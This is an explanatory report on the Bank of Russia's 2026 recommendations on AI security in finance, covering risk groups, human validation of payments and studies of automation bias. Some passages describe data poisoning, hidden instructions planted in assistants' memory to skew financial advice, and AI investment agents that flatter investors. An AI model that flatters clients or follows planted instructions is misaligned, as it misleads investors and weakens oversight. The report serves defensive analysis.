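# The Bank of Russia's 2026 recommendations on the safe use of AI in finance

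## What the Bank of Russia published and whom it addresses

The Bank of Russia is the country's central bank and also supervises insurers, brokers, payment firms and most other businesses in the financial market. On 16 June 2026 it published advice for these businesses on protecting artificial intelligence (AI) and its data against theft, tampering and disruption. The document is titled "Methodological recommendations of the Bank of Russia on ensuring information security in the development and application of artificial intelligence in the financial market" (the Recommendations). Its Russian title begins *Методические рекомендации Банка России по обеспечению информационной безопасности*. German Zubarev, a deputy governor, signed it.

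The Bank addresses its recommendations to banks and other credit institutions, foreign banks that work in Russia through branches, non-bank financial firms, professional service providers in the financial market, and participants in the national payment system. "Institution" below means any of these. Technology companies that sell AI to institutions are included only if they belong to one of these groups. The Bank tries to reach them indirectly, through the terms on which institutions buy from them.

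In its announcement, *AI security in finance* (2026), the Bank called the Recommendations its first document to systematise the risks of adopting AI, describe how attackers might carry out a cyberattack on an AI system, and recommend protections. They were the first from the Bank, but others in Russian finance had started earlier. The FinTech Association, an industry body, reported in *Безопасность ИИ* (2025) that its working group had spent 2024 listing the security threats to AI in financial technology firms, sorting them by stage of development and linking them to protective measures. The Recommendations have a similar structure, so some larger institutions had probably seen the approach before the Bank adopted it.

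### Legal status

Methodological recommendations are the Bank's advice on how to carry out a task. The Bank numbers them in a series marked МР, after the initials of the Russian name. The date and number stamps are blank on the copy the Bank posted online, but industry digests from an information-security firm (infosec.ru, 2026) and a consultancy (delret.ru, *Ежемесячная подборка новостей*, 2026) both give the number as 3-МР and the date as 16 June.

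The Bank's binding acts differ from the Recommendations in origin and form. The Bank's schedule of such acts for 2026, *План подготовки нормативных актов Банка России в 2026 году*, opens with acts that require official publication and that the Bank issues to carry out federal laws or Russia's international obligations. Work on a draft ends when the Governor signs it or the Board of Directors approves it. A draft ordinance on credit histories, *О внесении изменений в Положение Банка России* (2026), begins with a long list of the articles of federal law on which the Bank relies. The Recommendations have no such list and cite as their basis the Bank's own Code of Ethics for AI, which is itself advisory. A deputy governor signed them, they need to be published only on the Bank's website, and nearly every operative sentence uses the verb "to recommend".

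The Bank has used this kind of document to explain how banks should meet the requirements of a regulation that already binds them, as in *Методические рекомендации по управлению риском информационной безопасности и обеспечению операционной надежности*. It has also used it to introduce standards before institutions had to follow them. The audit firm FBK describes a case from March 2024 in *Банком России обозначены рекомендованные сроки внедрения стандартов ГОСТ Р 57580.3-2022*. Two national standards on information-security risk and operational reliability (an institution's ability to keep its core processes running without interruption) had been in force since February 2023, but nothing required or even advised institutions to apply them. Institutions were waiting for the Bank to refer to the standards in its regulations, but the Bank first issued recommendations with a suggested timetable.

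The six chapters of the Recommendations contain no penalty, deadline or duty to report to the Bank, so an institution that ignores them does not break any rule they create. The Bank does not make clear, in the chapters or the announcement, whether a supervisor could hold this against the institution in some other way, for example when judging its risk management as a whole.

Some of the recommendations also rely on existing legal obligations. For instance, the Bank recommends that institutions anonymize personal data using methods that meet the regulators' requirements, and that they process such data only with the consent that Russian law requires. An institution that ignores such advice may well be breaking the underlying law.

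### The path to soft regulation

The Bank of Russia set out its approach to AI in a consultation paper in November 2023. In the announcement of that paper, *Artificial intelligence in financial market* (2023), the Bank saw no immediate need to draft special rules for AI and described its approach as risk-based and technology-neutral. A risk-based approach places greater demands on an institution when its use of AI could do more harm. A technology-neutral approach regulates an activity, such as lending, in the same way whichever technique the institution uses. The Bank reported that market participants supported both ideas.

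The next step was the Code of Ethics, which the Bank sent to institutions on 9 July 2025 as an attachment to an information letter, *Информационное письмо Банка России о Кодексе этики*. It has five principles:

- **Human-centricity.** A client should be able to refuse dealings with AI, and to have an employee review a decision made with its help.
- **Fairness.** Institutions should leave nationality, language, race, religion and membership of parties or associations out of AI-assisted decisions.
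- **Transparency.** Institutions should tell clients about the use of AI where it is not obvious, and label most material that large generative models produce.
- **Security, reliability and efficiency.** Institutions should check their data and their AI for quality, protect both, and have staff ready to take over important functions if the AI is unavailable.
- **Responsible risk management.** Institutions should keep a register of their AI models, assign each a level of risk and record what goes wrong.

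The Code has one paragraph on information security. It advises institutions to take account of AI risks to information security and operational reliability, and to assess whether their countermeasures are sufficient at every stage of development and use. The advice is sound, but a security department could do little with it because it names no attacks or countermeasures. The Recommendations expand on this paragraph over more than thirty pages.

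Stanislav Korop, then acting director of the Bank's Financial Technology Department, explained in *Five principles for using AI* (2025) why the Code is advisory. He said the Bank had studied regulation abroad, consulted market participants, and concluded that soft regulation suited Russia best "at the current stage". Vladimir Kuznetsov (2025), a columnist for a Russian banking journal, also described the Code as voluntary, with general guidance rather than strict requirements.

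In November 2025 the Bank published a second consultation paper, *Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке* (2025), with a survey of institutions and a plan for the Code. Under the plan, the Bank would monitor whether institutions followed the Code, compile best practices with the market, and write guides expanding on individual principles. The Recommendations fit the description of such a guide for the security principle.

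*AI in finance* (2026), which the Bank published on 28 May 2026, reported on the discussion of the paper. In it, the Bank confirmed that it would pursue soft regulation and promised proposals for platforms on which institutions could share data and train AI together. Business Magazine's *CB Announces Soft Regulation and Trusted Data-Sharing Platforms for AI* (2026) reported 112 respondents, including banks, insurers, securities firms, industry associations and infrastructure organisations. These are largely the businesses that stricter rules would bind, so their preference for soft regulation is weak evidence that it protects clients. The Bank also said that the market already followed the Code, but gave no figures in the announcement. The Recommendations came out nineteen days after the announcement.

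In August 2026, large banks were signing a memorandum to join the Code, according to NewsProm.Ru's *Банки присоединяются к Кодексу нейросетевой этики ЦБ* (2026). VTB, one of the biggest, was among them. Banks that join express readiness to share experience with other institutions and help develop standards for the sector. The best-practice collection that the Bank planned for 2026 does not seem to have appeared by early December.

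The Bank has meanwhile become more concerned about the danger. On 4 December 2026 Interfax's *ЦБ назвал связанные с ИИ риски в полной мере актуальными* (2026) summarised the Bank's latest review of financial stability. The review said that the most advanced models make complex cyberattacks cheaper and shorten the time between finding a weakness and exploiting it. It judged the cyber risks of AI fully relevant to the Russian market. The Bank said it would continue monitoring, and Interfax still described the Code as advisory. Whether to move towards binding rules is a separate question, which also involves the cost of the protections.

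### How widely Russian institutions use AI

When the Bank announced the survey results (Bank of Russia, 2025), it said that one in five institutions already used AI and another third planned to introduce it within three years. In the paper itself, the Bank gave a higher total, with two-thirds of respondents either using AI or planning to within three years. The Bank did not reconcile these figures in its summary of the findings. Institutions running pilot projects may explain part of the difference.

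Use varies a good deal by type of business. Interfax's *Artificial intelligence becoming widespread at biggest Russian banks* (2025) took these shares from the paper:

| Part of the market | Share of respondents using AI |
|---|---|
| Insurers | 60% |
| Payment services | 33% |
| Securities market | 29% |
| Banks | 24%, with another 19% running pilots |

The figure for banks understates how many customers deal with AI, because it counts a small regional bank and Sberbank, the country's largest, as one respondent each. Eleven of the twelve banks that the Bank of Russia classes as systemically important used traditional, non-generative AI for credit scoring (estimating how likely a borrower is to repay) and risk management. These banks reported that their AI worked with close to 100% autonomy when scoring individuals and small and medium-sized businesses, with software both issuing the loan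 and reviewing the decision. Employees develop and check the model, decide when to put it into service, and must still take part in decisions on complex products and large sums.

This much automation is rare elsewhere. More than 90% of all respondents had no process in which AI worked with high autonomy or without human intervention. The Recommendations therefore address a few very large institutions with automated lending and many others that have hardly begun to automate. The Bank of Russia allows for this difference by advising that protective measures be proportionate to the risks and the scale of possible consequences. The large institutions are also moving fast. Sberbank's chief executive, Herman Gref, said in November 2025 that the bank would more than double its investment in AI, to 350 billion roubles in 2026.

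Russian businesses in general seem to use AI more widely than they protect it. In a survey by the technology company K2 and the security firm Kaspersky, cited by infosec.ru, 59% of large companies used several types of AI service, but only 18% had managed processes in place to protect the AI they developed themselves. The survey was not limited to finance, where security is usually stricter, so it is only weak evidence about banks and insurers.

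### Basic concepts

In *Применение искусственного интеллекта в финансовой отрасли*, Aleksei Sidoryuk of the FinTech Association defines AI as a set of technological solutions that imitates human cognitive functions and, on particular tasks, achieves results comparable to those of human intellectual work. This definition is broad enough to cover both the credit-scoring programs that banks have used for years and newer chatbots. For definitions of its own terms, the Bank of Russia refers readers to Russia's national AI strategy and to national standards, including the Russian version of an international standard on AI terminology.

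The *model* is the part of the technology that turns an input into an output. To build one for credit scoring, for example, developers collect records of past loans, each with details of the borrower and a label showing whether the borrower repaid. These records are the *training data*. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then try the model on *test data*, records they kept out of the training, because good results on the training data prove little about how the model will do on new cases. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, is trained in a similar way on enormous quantities of text, and its output is also text.

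An *AI system* is the model together with everything that makes it usable. For a lender, this might include the online application form, the link to the credit history bureau and the program that sends approved loans for payment. An attacker can target any of these parts, and some of the attacks are ordinary cyberattacks that would work just as well without a model.

The Bank divides a model's life cycle into four stages: data preparation, development, training and testing, and operation. This division matters for security because models are vulnerable in different ways at different stages. An attacker needs access to the data during preparation, but during operation may only need to send the model a carefully crafted request, as any customer could.

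The Bank advises each institution to adopt an internal policy that puts the three traditional aims of information security first.

*Confidentiality* means that only those with a right to information can access it. An attacker violates it by copying the loan records, or by querying the finished model until its answers reveal details of particular borrowers.

*Integrity* means that nobody has altered data or software without authorization. If someone changes the labels on past loans so that defaulters appear as good payers, the training will run normally but produce a bad model. The Bank extends this aim to the transmission of the model's outputs, since someone could change a correct score before it reaches the person who decides.

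*Availability* means the system works when the institution needs it. If a flood of requests stops a scoring model, lending stops too, even though no data has been leaked or corrupted.

The Bank also aims for resilience, the ability to keep working through a security incident, and for sufficient explainability or predictability of what the model does. Explainability is an unusual aim for a security policy, but it can help staff detect tampering. Staff who cannot tell why a model refused a loan will also find it hard to tell a tampered model from one that is merely wrong.

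### The parts of the document

The six chapters take up only thirteen pages. Most of the technical detail is in the appendices, and Chapter 3 in particular is hard to understand without the first four of them.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Chapter 1 | Purpose, addressees and definitions |
| Chapter 2 | Six groups of risk, their possible consequences, and advice on human validation (a check by a person, with the power to change the result) |
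| Chapter 3 | How to draw up a threat model, a document on who could attack the system and how, and how to choose protections |
| Chapter 4 | The internal security policy and who answers for it |
| Chapter 5 | AI services from outside suppliers, and open-source components |
| Chapter 6 | One sentence, on publication on the Bank's website |
| Appendix 1 | Attackers' tactics and techniques, from gathering information to causing damage |
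| Appendix 2 | Eight threats, matched to the four stages of a model's life |
| Appendix 3 | The same threats, matched to methods of attack and to protections |
| Appendix 4 | Descriptions of 21 protective measures |
| Appendix 5 | Main provisions for the internal security policy |

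## The six groups of risk, and the risks left out

In Chapter 2 of the Recommendations, the Bank lists the risks to information security and operational reliability when an institution uses AI. It sorts them into six groups and gives a cause for every group and an effect for all but one.

| Paragraph | Risk | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Poor data management | Training on poisoned, outdated or incorrect data | The AI system malfunctions |
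| 2.1.2 | Loss of confidentiality | Security threats to AI technology, among other causes | People gain access to information they have no right to; breach of copyright or other intellectual property |
| 2.1.3 | Malfunction of the model | Security threats to AI technology | Hallucinations, data drift and other decline in quality, leading to wrong conclusions and decisions |
| 2.1.4 | Insufficient explainability or predictability | Results that are hard to interpret | Wrong conclusions and decisions |
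| 2.1.5 | Suppliers and open-source components | Deliberate or careless acts by a supplier's staff; weaknesses in the components | None given |
| 2.1.6 | Interruption of operations | Deliberate or careless acts affecting the AI system | Core processes stop |

The groups overlap. If a bank buys a poisoned data set from a supplier and the data corrupts a credit-scoring model, the incident belongs to three groups. The overlap matters little in a checklist, but an institution that counts its incidents by group will need its own rule to avoid counting some more than once.

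### Data and confidentiality

Fraud detection illustrates the data risk. A bank trains a model on past payments labelled honest or fraudulent. Customers can take weeks to notice a theft, so some of the latest frauds are still labelled honest when the model is trained, and the model will tend to let the newest kind of fraud through. A criminal could cause the same problem on purpose (data poisoning) by making many small payments in a new pattern between his own accounts and never disputing them.

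Confidentiality can also fail without an attacker. Suppose a loan officer pastes a client's application, with passport details and income, into a public chatbot to get a summary. The data is now on an outside company's servers, and the bank may be unable to get it back. In the Code of Ethics, the Bank of Russia had already advised institutions to prevent restricted data from spreading when staff and clients use large generative models.

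### Hallucinations and data drift

The Bank of Russia defines hallucinations as output that contains meaningless, incorrect or mistaken statements, which may look plausible. For example, a bank's chatbot might tell a saver that she can close a fixed-term deposit early and keep the interest, when her contract does not allow this. A language model produces text that is likely to follow the text before it, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one, so the saver cannot tell from the wording whether the answer is correct.

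Data drift is a change in data over time that makes a model trained on older data less accurate. For example, suppose a bank lends 100,000 roubles to each of 10,000 borrowers whom its scoring model puts in the same risk band. In the years from which the training data came, 8% of such borrowers defaulted. The bank earns 8,000 roubles when a borrower repays and loses 60,000 when one defaults. Its average profit per loan is

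0.92 × 8,000 − 0.08 × 60,000 = 2,560 roubles,

or 25.6 million roubles for the whole band. Then the economy slows, and 13% of the same kind of borrower default. The model's estimate is still 8%, because nothing inside the model has changed, and the bank goes on lending on the same terms. The average result is now

0.87 × 8,000 − 0.13 × 60,000 = −840 roubles,

a loss of 8.4 million on the band. The bank breaks even at a default rate of about 11.8%, so it should have raised its price or stopped lending to this band once the rate passed that point.

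The bank may well notice late. If it counts a loan as defaulted after 90 days without payment, loans issued today will provide no evidence for at least three months. Comparing new applicants with those in the training data is quicker but would not help here, since the applicants look the same and only their behaviour has changed. Testing whether the model ranks borrowers correctly would also miss the problem if defaults have risen in every risk band, because the order is still right and only the predicted percentages are wrong.

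Repayment of Russian mortgages has recently worsened in this way, on a smaller scale. The Bank of Russia reported in its decisions on macroprudential policy (2026) that the share of mortgages on flats with payments more than 90 days overdue rose from 0.6% on 1 April 2025 to 1.0% a year later. Most of the increase came from loans issued in 2023–2024 under a large subsidised programme. These are shares of all outstanding loans, not default rates among new borrowers, and they do not prove that any bank's model failed. But a model trained on mortgages from before the programme may have had little data on borrowers like those who used it.

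A crisis can change the figures much more. According to the Bank's financial stability review (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, loans in the two worst quality categories made up 7.6% of lending to small and medium-sized businesses. After the crisis of 2014–2015 the share was 24%. A model trained only on recent years has no data from such conditions.

### Explainability, suppliers and interruptions

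The Bank's wording on explainability leaves out a step in the reasoning. When a model is hard to interpret, staff are less likely to notice its wrong answers, but the difficulty of interpreting it does not cause them. Suppose a lender refuses a shopkeeper a loan because of a model's score, which is based on several hundred variables, and the shopkeeper complains. If the employee who reviews the case sees only the score, he has little reason to overturn the refusal, even if the model wrongly treated the shop's seasonal income as a sign of trouble.

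A plain-language explanation of an AI decision is not enough by itself, because a language model can produce a convincing explanation that does not match the calculation behind the decision. Some banks consider the problem solved. An *Izvestia* article about investment technology at the state-controlled bank VTB is titled *«Наш ИИ любое решение объясняет понятным языком»* (2026), or "Our AI explains any decision in plain language". This is the bank's own claim, as the article features Alexander Kazakov, who heads its brokerage products directorate.

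The Bank lists causes of supplier risk but no effect, probably because a supplier's mistake can lead to any of the other five risks. For example, clients of T-Bank's investment service can now analyse their portfolios with Alice AI, a product of the technology company Yandex, according to CNews' *«Т-Банк Инвестиции» добавили «Алису AI» для анализа инвестиционного портфеля* (2026). There is no sign that anything has gone wrong, but a careless update at Yandex could make the analysis misleading and harm T-Bank's clients.

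Interruption matters most where software has to answer at once. A bank might, for example, handle 200 transfers a second and hold each one until a fraud model has scored it. If a faulty update stopped the model for half an hour, 360,000 transfers would be waiting, and the bank would have to either release them unchecked or keep its customers' money frozen. The Code recommends that employees take over, but at two minutes per transfer they would need 12,000 hours to clear the queue, so in practice the bank would need a simpler automatic check in reserve.

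### Attacks and ordinary failures

The Bank lists both deliberate attacks and ordinary failures, and does not always distinguish between them. It attributes model malfunctions to security threats, but its examples, hallucinations and data drift, normally occur without an attacker.

Attacks and failures are worth treating together because they can look the same at first. If defaults rise in one risk band, the economy may have changed, someone may have poisoned the training data, or a gang may have worked out which answers on the application form raise the score. Staff who watch the default rate will notice the rise without having to know its cause.

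The right response depends on the cause, however. The usual fix for drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but if that data is poisoned, retraining repeats the damage. The likelihood of an attack is also harder to judge. A bank can estimate from past years how often a model loses accuracy on its own, but attackers choose when to act and change methods when the old ones stop working.

The eight threats in Chapter 3, on threat models, include only things an attacker might do, such as stealing training data or replacing the model. Drift is not among them. A security department that works only from this list could protect a scoring model against sabotage and still let it go out of date. The Bank addresses ordinary decline in the Code, which advises regular quality checks. The two documents therefore need to be read together, but in a large bank they may well go to different departments.

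### How institutions are to rate the risks

The Bank advises institutions to consider the six groups when deciding whether AI makes sense for a task or business process, choosing a particular technology, arranging information security, and managing AI risks in general. The first of these is the most useful time to consider them, because an institution can still easily decide against AI.

For the assessment itself, the Bank refers institutions to eight factors in paragraph 6.7 of the Code:

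- where the institution uses the AI, for example in serving clients, managing risk or running critical processes;
- whether its developers used restricted data;
- how much money or reputation the institution could lose;
- how many clients it serves with the help of the AI;
- how explainable the AI's decisions are;
- whether a third party developed the AI;
- whether any data sets came from third parties or the open internet;
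- whether the AI has already been involved in incidents.

A model that approves consumer loans for a million clients would rate high on several of these, while a program that sorts internal mail would rate high on almost none. Cases in between are harder to rate because the Bank of Russia sets no weights or thresholds and leaves each institution to design its own scale. Two banks could therefore follow the recommendations and still rate the same model differently. The difference matters because the Bank recommends human validation only where an institution has rated its own risks as high.

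Paragraph 2.4 of the Recommendations lists six kinds of consequence to take into account: violation of individuals' rights, freedoms and lawful interests; disruption of the institution's work, including through a bad management decision made with AI; financial loss; damage to reputation; disruption of other organisations' systems or services, including along the supply chain; and instability of the financial system.

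This list covers more than the eight factors do. The factors measure the money that the institution might lose, but not what a single client might lose or how other institutions might be affected. The Bank names harm to clients, other firms and the financial system but provides no way to measure it. An institution has the least reason to weigh this harm properly, because others bear most of it.

### Discrimination

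An AI system can meet every aim of information security and still do harm. For example, a scoring model with clean data, no leaks and no interruptions might refuse loans to members of a minority more often than to other people who are just as likely to repay. The six groups do not include discrimination. The Recommendations come closest to it when they mention individuals' rights among the consequences.

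The Code goes much further, advising institutions to leave factors such as race and religion out of their decisions and to check that their data on different social groups is complete, current and reliable. The list of excluded factors is open-ended, but sex, age and disability are not on it. Elsewhere, the Code mentions age, education and disability as sources of vulnerability that institutions should consider when making services accessible.

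Removing a factor from a model does not remove its influence. In a region where people who speak a minority language live mostly in certain districts, a client's address gives the model much of the same information as the client's language. To find out whether this affects lending, a bank would have to compare refusals and defaults across language groups. The Code, which covers the inputs to a decision better than the results, does not advise banks to make this comparison.

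### Poor advice to customers

The Bank treats a false statement by a chatbot as a malfunction. But advice can be factually correct and still be bad for the person receiving it, such as when an assistant recommends volatile shares to a pensioner who will need the money within a year.

The Bank took up this problem in its financial stability review of 4 December 2026. According to RIA Novosti's *ЦБ перечислил риски использования ИИ для потребителей финуслуг* (2026), the Bank warned that general-purpose AI assistants do not always assess whether a recommendation suits the client's investment profile, can give false information and bear no responsibility for the consequences. It also asked whether existing regulation and liability rules are sufficient for AI agents, programs that can answer questions and also take actions, such as placing an order.

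Some of the bad advice may be deliberate. The Bank saw a risk that advertising in assistants will covertly promote financial products, and it reported attempts to plant hidden instructions in assistants' memory to influence their recommendations, including in finance. The Recommendations cover attacks such as planting instructions, but not the technology companies whose assistants many investors use.

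The review also covered fraud. AI lets criminals hold many more conversations with victims by automating them. In the United States, losses in investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI exceeded $630 million in 2025. This figure depends on what victims noticed and reported, so it is a poor measure of how much AI added to the losses.

The Bank had warned investors directly two months before. On 8 October 2026 Mikhail Mamuta, a deputy governor, spoke at an investment forum held by Sber, the group around Sberbank. According to Kommersant's *В ЦБ уточнили главный недостаток ИИ-агентов при планировании инвестиций* (2026), he said the main fault of AI agents in planning investments is that they adapt to the investor and begin to flatter him. The investor hears that his plan is excellent, believes he is clever and relies on the recommendations more and more blindly. Mamuta advised people to make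 investment decisions themselves. He said they could delegate simple trades that they repeat many times, provided they understand why and how each trade happens.

Flattery is hard to fit into the six groups. When a model flatters a customer, it has not broken down, no one has attacked it, and the customer is probably satisfied. In the Code, the Bank advises institutions to measure client satisfaction, which might even reward flattery. Its advice to give clients full and accurate information about the risks of AI is more helpful, but the Code has no advice on whether a recommendation should suit the client's means and plans.

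The Bank also expects an AI helper for consumers to appear in 2027, according to Vedomosti's *ЦБ ждет появления ИИ-помощника для потребителей в 2027 году* (2026). Life.ru's *Мелкий шрифт больше не помеха* (2026) describes a tool that will explain the terms and risks of loans, deposits and insurance, but does not mention investments. The helper could help people who would otherwise sign a contract without reading it, though it could also hallucinate.

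### Investors acting alike

In the December review the Bank also warned that AI may lead many investors to make the same choices. A few companies develop the models and train them on similar data, so different models may give the same recommendations. The Bank expected these recommendations to favour American shares, technology companies and whatever has traded most actively in recent months. If many AI agents react in the same way to the same signals, prices may also swing more sharply when markets are under stress.

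This makes second opinions less useful. Mamuta said in October that most investors consult several agents and choose the option that suits them best. If the models share training data, they may make the same mistakes, and three assistants that agree may provide little more evidence than one.

The bias towards American shares probably matters less in Russia than elsewhere. According to Interfax, the Bank noted that Russian investors have limited access to the securities of foreign AI companies, though a global fall in their prices could affect the Russian economy indirectly. Life.ru's *ЦБ не исключает, что ИИ-пузырь на мировом рынке может лопнуть* (2026) reported that the Bank does not rule out such a fall and sees a main threat in the gap between spending on AI infrastructure and the income needed to pay for it.

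Investors could also crowd into Russian securities, and the number of users is already large. CNews' *С начала 2026 г. инвестиционными ИИ-сервисами воспользовались 1,5 млн человек* (2026) reported 1.5 million users for the AI services of Sber's investment arm alone. This figure does not measure how many of them followed the advice or with how much money.

The Code does not help with the risk that investors crowd into the same shares. Its advice concerns each institution's conduct separately, and crowding can happen even when every institution's AI works as intended.

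### Dependence on a few suppliers

The Recommendations cover suppliers as a risk to the institution that uses them. The Bank's December review described a risk to the whole sector. Financial institutions increasingly depend on interconnected technologies, cloud services and a limited number of outside suppliers, so a cyber incident at one large supplier could have systemic consequences.

An institution cannot see this danger in its own risk assessment. Suppose twenty banks each use a different supplier, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. All twenty banks will practically never be hit at once. If they all move to one equally reliable supplier, each bank's own risk is still 1%, but so is the chance that all twenty are hit together. If the shared supplier is slightly more reliable than the others, moving even reduces each bank's own risk.

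A supplier can also become unavailable without any attack or error. According to Prime's *Развитие ИИ усиливает масштаб и сложность кибератак на финансовый сектор* (2026), the review noted that governments and developers have at times restricted access to new models, and cited the US government's limits on models from the American company Anthropic. Paragraph 2.1.5 lists staff misconduct and technical weaknesses as causes, but not a decision to withdraw the service.

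In the Code, the Bank treats AI developed by a third party as a reason for a higher risk rating, but again for each institution separately. The Code does not provide for institutions to record each model's supplier in the registers it recommends, or to send those registers to the Bank. If institutions did both, the Bank could count how many of them rely on the same supplier.

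## When a person should check what the AI has done

In paragraph 2.5 of the Recommendations, the Bank of Russia advises institutions to have a person check the work of an AI system. The advice applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- the AI carries out operations automatically;
- the process is critical, such as payments or the accounting systems that record the institution's main business;
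- the institution itself has rated the information-security risks of the AI as high.

In that case the Bank recommends that a person validate the results of the operations and be able to change them.

The Bank does not define a critical process, and its two examples do not settle what counts as one. Interfax reported that the largest banks have almost completely automated the scoring of ordinary loans. A bank might call lending critical because it provides most of its income, or not critical because a loan, unlike many payments, can wait a day. The Bank also does not specify what the person checking the AI should know, or whether that person may belong to the team that built the model. Appendix 4 briefly describes 21 protective measures, including encryption and penetration testing, but human validation is not among them.

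The Code of Ethics advises institutions to ensure that staff control the decisions of any AI rated as high-risk, whether or not the process is critical. Its advice on reviewing a decision at a client's request applies whatever the AI's rating. Such a review works fairly well for a refused loan, since the applicant knows about the refusal, but it is little use for a wrong entry in the bank's own accounts, which no client sees.

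### Before or after the operation

The Bank described its advice differently to the public. In its announcement of 16 June, it recommended that "the relevant operation be confirmed by a human employee". Confirming a payment normally means approving it before the money leaves. Paragraph 2.5, however, refers to the results of operations that the AI has already performed (*выполненных*), which a person can check afterwards. The announcement also doesn't mention the power to change the result.

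A check after the event therefore seems to satisfy paragraph 2.5, as long as the person can still correct the result. If an AI system books a fee to the wrong account, an accountant can reverse the entry the next morning. If it sends a customer's savings to a fraudster who withdraws the cash within minutes, a later review cannot undo the transfer. For fast payments, the bank would have to check before sending the money or hold doubtful transfers for a while. The Code supports this reading because it advises prior, current and subsequent control of risks, depending on how the institution uses the AI.

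It is less clear whether a bank may check only a sample, but the wording of paragraph 2.5 probably permits it. The Bank of Russia did not write "all" or "every" there, and elsewhere in the Recommendations it advises that protective measures be proportionate to the risks. But no one validates the operations outside the sample, and the advice applies only where the risk is already high. A compliance officer who had read only the announcement would conclude that checking a sample is not permitted.

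### The dispute over payments

The announcement's version drew an objection within a day. On 17 June, Kommersant reported in *ЦБ РФ опубликовал рекомендации банкам по безопасному использованию ИИ* (2026) that having bank staff confirm every decision in payment operations could be the greatest difficulty and would make the technology pointless.

On 22 June the business magazine Expert published a statement from the Bank's press service in *ЦБ рекомендовал банкам привлекать человека при использовании ИИ в ряде операций* (2026). The press service again recommended that an employee confirm operations in critical processes, such as payments, where the information-security risks are high. It added that institutions could create their own threat models. The Bank did not explain in the statement whether checking a sample is enough.

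If a bank handled one million payments a day and an employee needed 30 seconds to check each one, checking them all would take about 8,300 hours of work a day.

| What staff check | Payments a day | Hours of work | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every payment | 1,000,000 | about 8,300 | about 1,040 |
| One payment in ten | 100,000 | about 830 | about 104 |
| Only the 0.1% that the bank's software flags as doubtful | 1,000 | about 8 | about 1 |

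Checking every payment would take more than a thousand people a day, working without breaks, whereas one person can check the flagged payments. The objection is therefore sound if the Bank wants every payment checked.

Reviewing only the flagged payments can catch most of the errors that a full review would catch, while delaying far fewer honest customers. Suppose that 200 of the million payments are wrong, that the flagged thousand include 150 of these, and that reviewers recognise a wrong payment 80% of the time. One reviewer checking the flagged payments then stops 120 wrong payments, while a thousand reviewers checking all million stop 160. If reviewers also hold up 4% of the good payments they see, the single reviewer delays 34 honest customers, and the thousand reviewers delay almost 40,000.

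The thousand reviewers would also probably not stay at 80% for long, because the work would be very dull. Each would check 960 payments in a shift and come across a wrong one about once in five shifts. The person checking the flagged payments would have much more reason to pay attention, since about one in seven of those is wrong.

If the model that approves payments also flags doubtful ones for human review, an attacker who deceives it can get a payment approved and keep it from being reviewed. A bank can guard against this with flags that do not depend on the model, such as those triggered by a large sum, a new recipient or an unfamiliar device.

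A bank can also check a random sample of payments to detect widespread errors. If someone tampered with the model and 1% of all payments went wrong, a random thousand of the day's million payments would contain about ten wrong ones, and the bank would know by the evening. The sample is almost useless for stopping individual mistakes, since it would normally contain a wrong payment on only about one day in five. A sensible bank would review the flagged payments before sending them and a small random sample afterwards.

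Some banks avoid the problem by automating less. Anton Stasenok, head of the AI centre at the state-owned bank PSB, told Expert that the bank deliberately uses as little AI as possible, or none, in especially sensitive processes (*ЦБ начал учить банки защищаться от галлюцинаций ИИ*, 2026). PSB does use AI in lending, fraud prevention and investment recommendations.

### How well people catch errors

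The 80% in the example is a guess, and research gives reasons to doubt that reviewers would do so well. People tend to rely too much on automated systems, which is known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a fraudulent payment because the system marked it as safe. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automation bias persists with new AI tools, and its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

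In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested reviewers on a task that resembles clerical work in a bank. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check carbon dioxide emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled the figures, so they knew which were wrong. They randomly varied whether the first three of ten figures were correct, whether a participant who rejected a figure also had to supply the right one, and whether good work earned a bonus. A week earlier, the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI.

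People who had to supply the correction accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. The finding about corrections is the most useful for a bank, because many approval systems have the same fault of letting employees approve with one click but making them fill in a form to object.

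*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who work mainly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, about half from banking and the rest from personnel. Each participant saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire.

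The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. The would-be borrowers had received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and had decided how much to return to the lender. The bankers earned whatever one of their chosen borrowers had returned. Some professionals decided alone, while others had advice from an AI that either ignored gender and nationality or used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who had advice which kind of AI it came from.

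The professionals often ignored the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. They were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. The advice still influenced them, however. Without AI they somewhat favoured women, with the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the discriminatory AI they favoured men. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's policy innovation unit, concluded from the experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

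Gaudeul and colleagues interpret their result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow advice from software, and not as automation bias. This matters for paragraph 2.5 because a person with the power to change a result can also make it worse. For example, a fraud model might rightly block a transfer, and an employee might release it because the customer sounds upset and insists that the payment is urgent. The experiment is a limited guide to banking because the sums were a few euros and the participants chose between two applicants with advice in front of them, while a reviewer under paragraph 2.5 checks something the AI has already done.

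Other studies find that people follow wrong advice only occasionally. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. Switching to a wrong recommendation counted as automation bias. The rate was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. The design could not detect errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. These may be the greater danger in payments, where a reviewer sees thousands of transactions that the system has passed as normal.

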